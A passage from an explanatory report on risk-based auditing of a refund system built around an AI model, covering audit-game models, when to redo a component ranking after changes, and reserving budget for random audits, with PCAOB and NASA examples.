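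Later work makes the game more realistic. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) allows several auditors who can each examine only some targets. For example, a security specialist could examine the connector but not the reviewers. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study how to audit many people who may misreport information to gain a benefit. They assume that people who are indifferent between options choose the one that is worst for the auditor. There may then be no best plan, because the auditor can get as close as it likes to the best result without reaching it. This is why the table has "just under 60%". At exactly 60%, the developer might neglect the connector, and the chance of catching the neglect would be only 40%.

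These models require the auditor to know what the developer would gain by neglecting a component, and the two-component example also assumes that an audit always finds the neglect. Real auditors don't know the gains or their own success rate very well. But the case for some randomness doesn't depend on exact figures, because if a component has no chance of being audited, the developer can neglect it without risking being caught.

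### When to redo the ranking

A ranking applies to one version of a system. The table shows how three changes to the refund system would affect the first-order indices. All other figures are the same as in the version with independent estimates.

| Change | Assumed effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | P has the same mean, but its ratio of standard deviation to mean rises from 0.5 to 1 | The model rises from 8.3% to 19%, level with the check |
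| New tool | Twice as much harm comes through the connector, and the standard deviation of D doubles too | The connector rises from 8.3% to 27%, level with the check |
| New vendor for the check | F has the same mean, but its ratio rises from 1 to 2 | The check rises from 33% to 46% |

In the first and third rows, the ranking changes because old test results are weaker evidence about the new version, even though the expected harm stays the same. A new use, such as handling insurance claims as well as refunds, could introduce different harms, so the auditor should revisit the list of components and the formula.

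The operator should write down the triggers in advance, because it will otherwise be tempting to call every update minor. Besides changes to the system, the list should include any measured rate outside its 90% range and any incident that followed a path missing from the formula. A fixed date is also useful, because customers and fraudsters can change their behaviour even when the software stays the same. New analysis alone can change the order too. *Debris is Shuttle's Biggest Threat* reports that a revised NASA study provisionally put orbital debris at the top of the shuttle's risks, where few had ranked it before.

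### Keeping part of the budget out of the ranking

No check will catch every mistake in a ranking, so the auditor should reserve part of the budget for audits that don't depend on the ranking. Some of this reserve can pay for minimum coverage, with a short test of every component and a deep audit of each at long intervals. The rest can pay for deep audits of components chosen at random. The PCAOB uses both methods. It inspects even the smaller firms at least once every three years, and in 2025 it randomly chose 12 of the 64 audits (19%) it reviewed at each of the three firms above.

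The lottery can divert effort from more useful audits. With 14 expert-weeks, the best plan for the refund system was to audit the reviewer and the check, which would remove 17 units of variance. If the lottery picks the connector, the best plan that includes it is to audit the connector and the check, which would remove 11. Losing 6 units is a lot for one round, but if the lottery replaces the reviewer with the connector in one round out of five, the average loss is only 1.2 units per round, or 7%.

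This calculation assumes that the distributions are right. If D's ratio is 5, auditing the connector and the check would remove about 27 units, while the usual plan would still remove only 17. Auditing the connector instead of the reviewer every time would be worthwhile only if the auditor thought there was at least a 38% chance that the ratio was 5 rather than 2. An occasional audit needs much less justification, because it also deters neglect and helps reveal mistakes in the ranking.

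A lottery can miss a component for a long time. If the connector has a one in five chance of being picked each round, it has a 33% chance of not being picked in five rounds, so minimum coverage also needs a fixed deadline.

There is no established figure for how much to reserve. It makes sense to reserve more when the ranking is new, when the intervals on ranks overlap heavily, or just after a major change. For example, according to Jim Hamilton's blog (2022), the PCAOB significantly increased the percentage of audits it selected at random in its 2021 inspections, especially at the largest firms, because the effects of COVID-19 were unpredictable.
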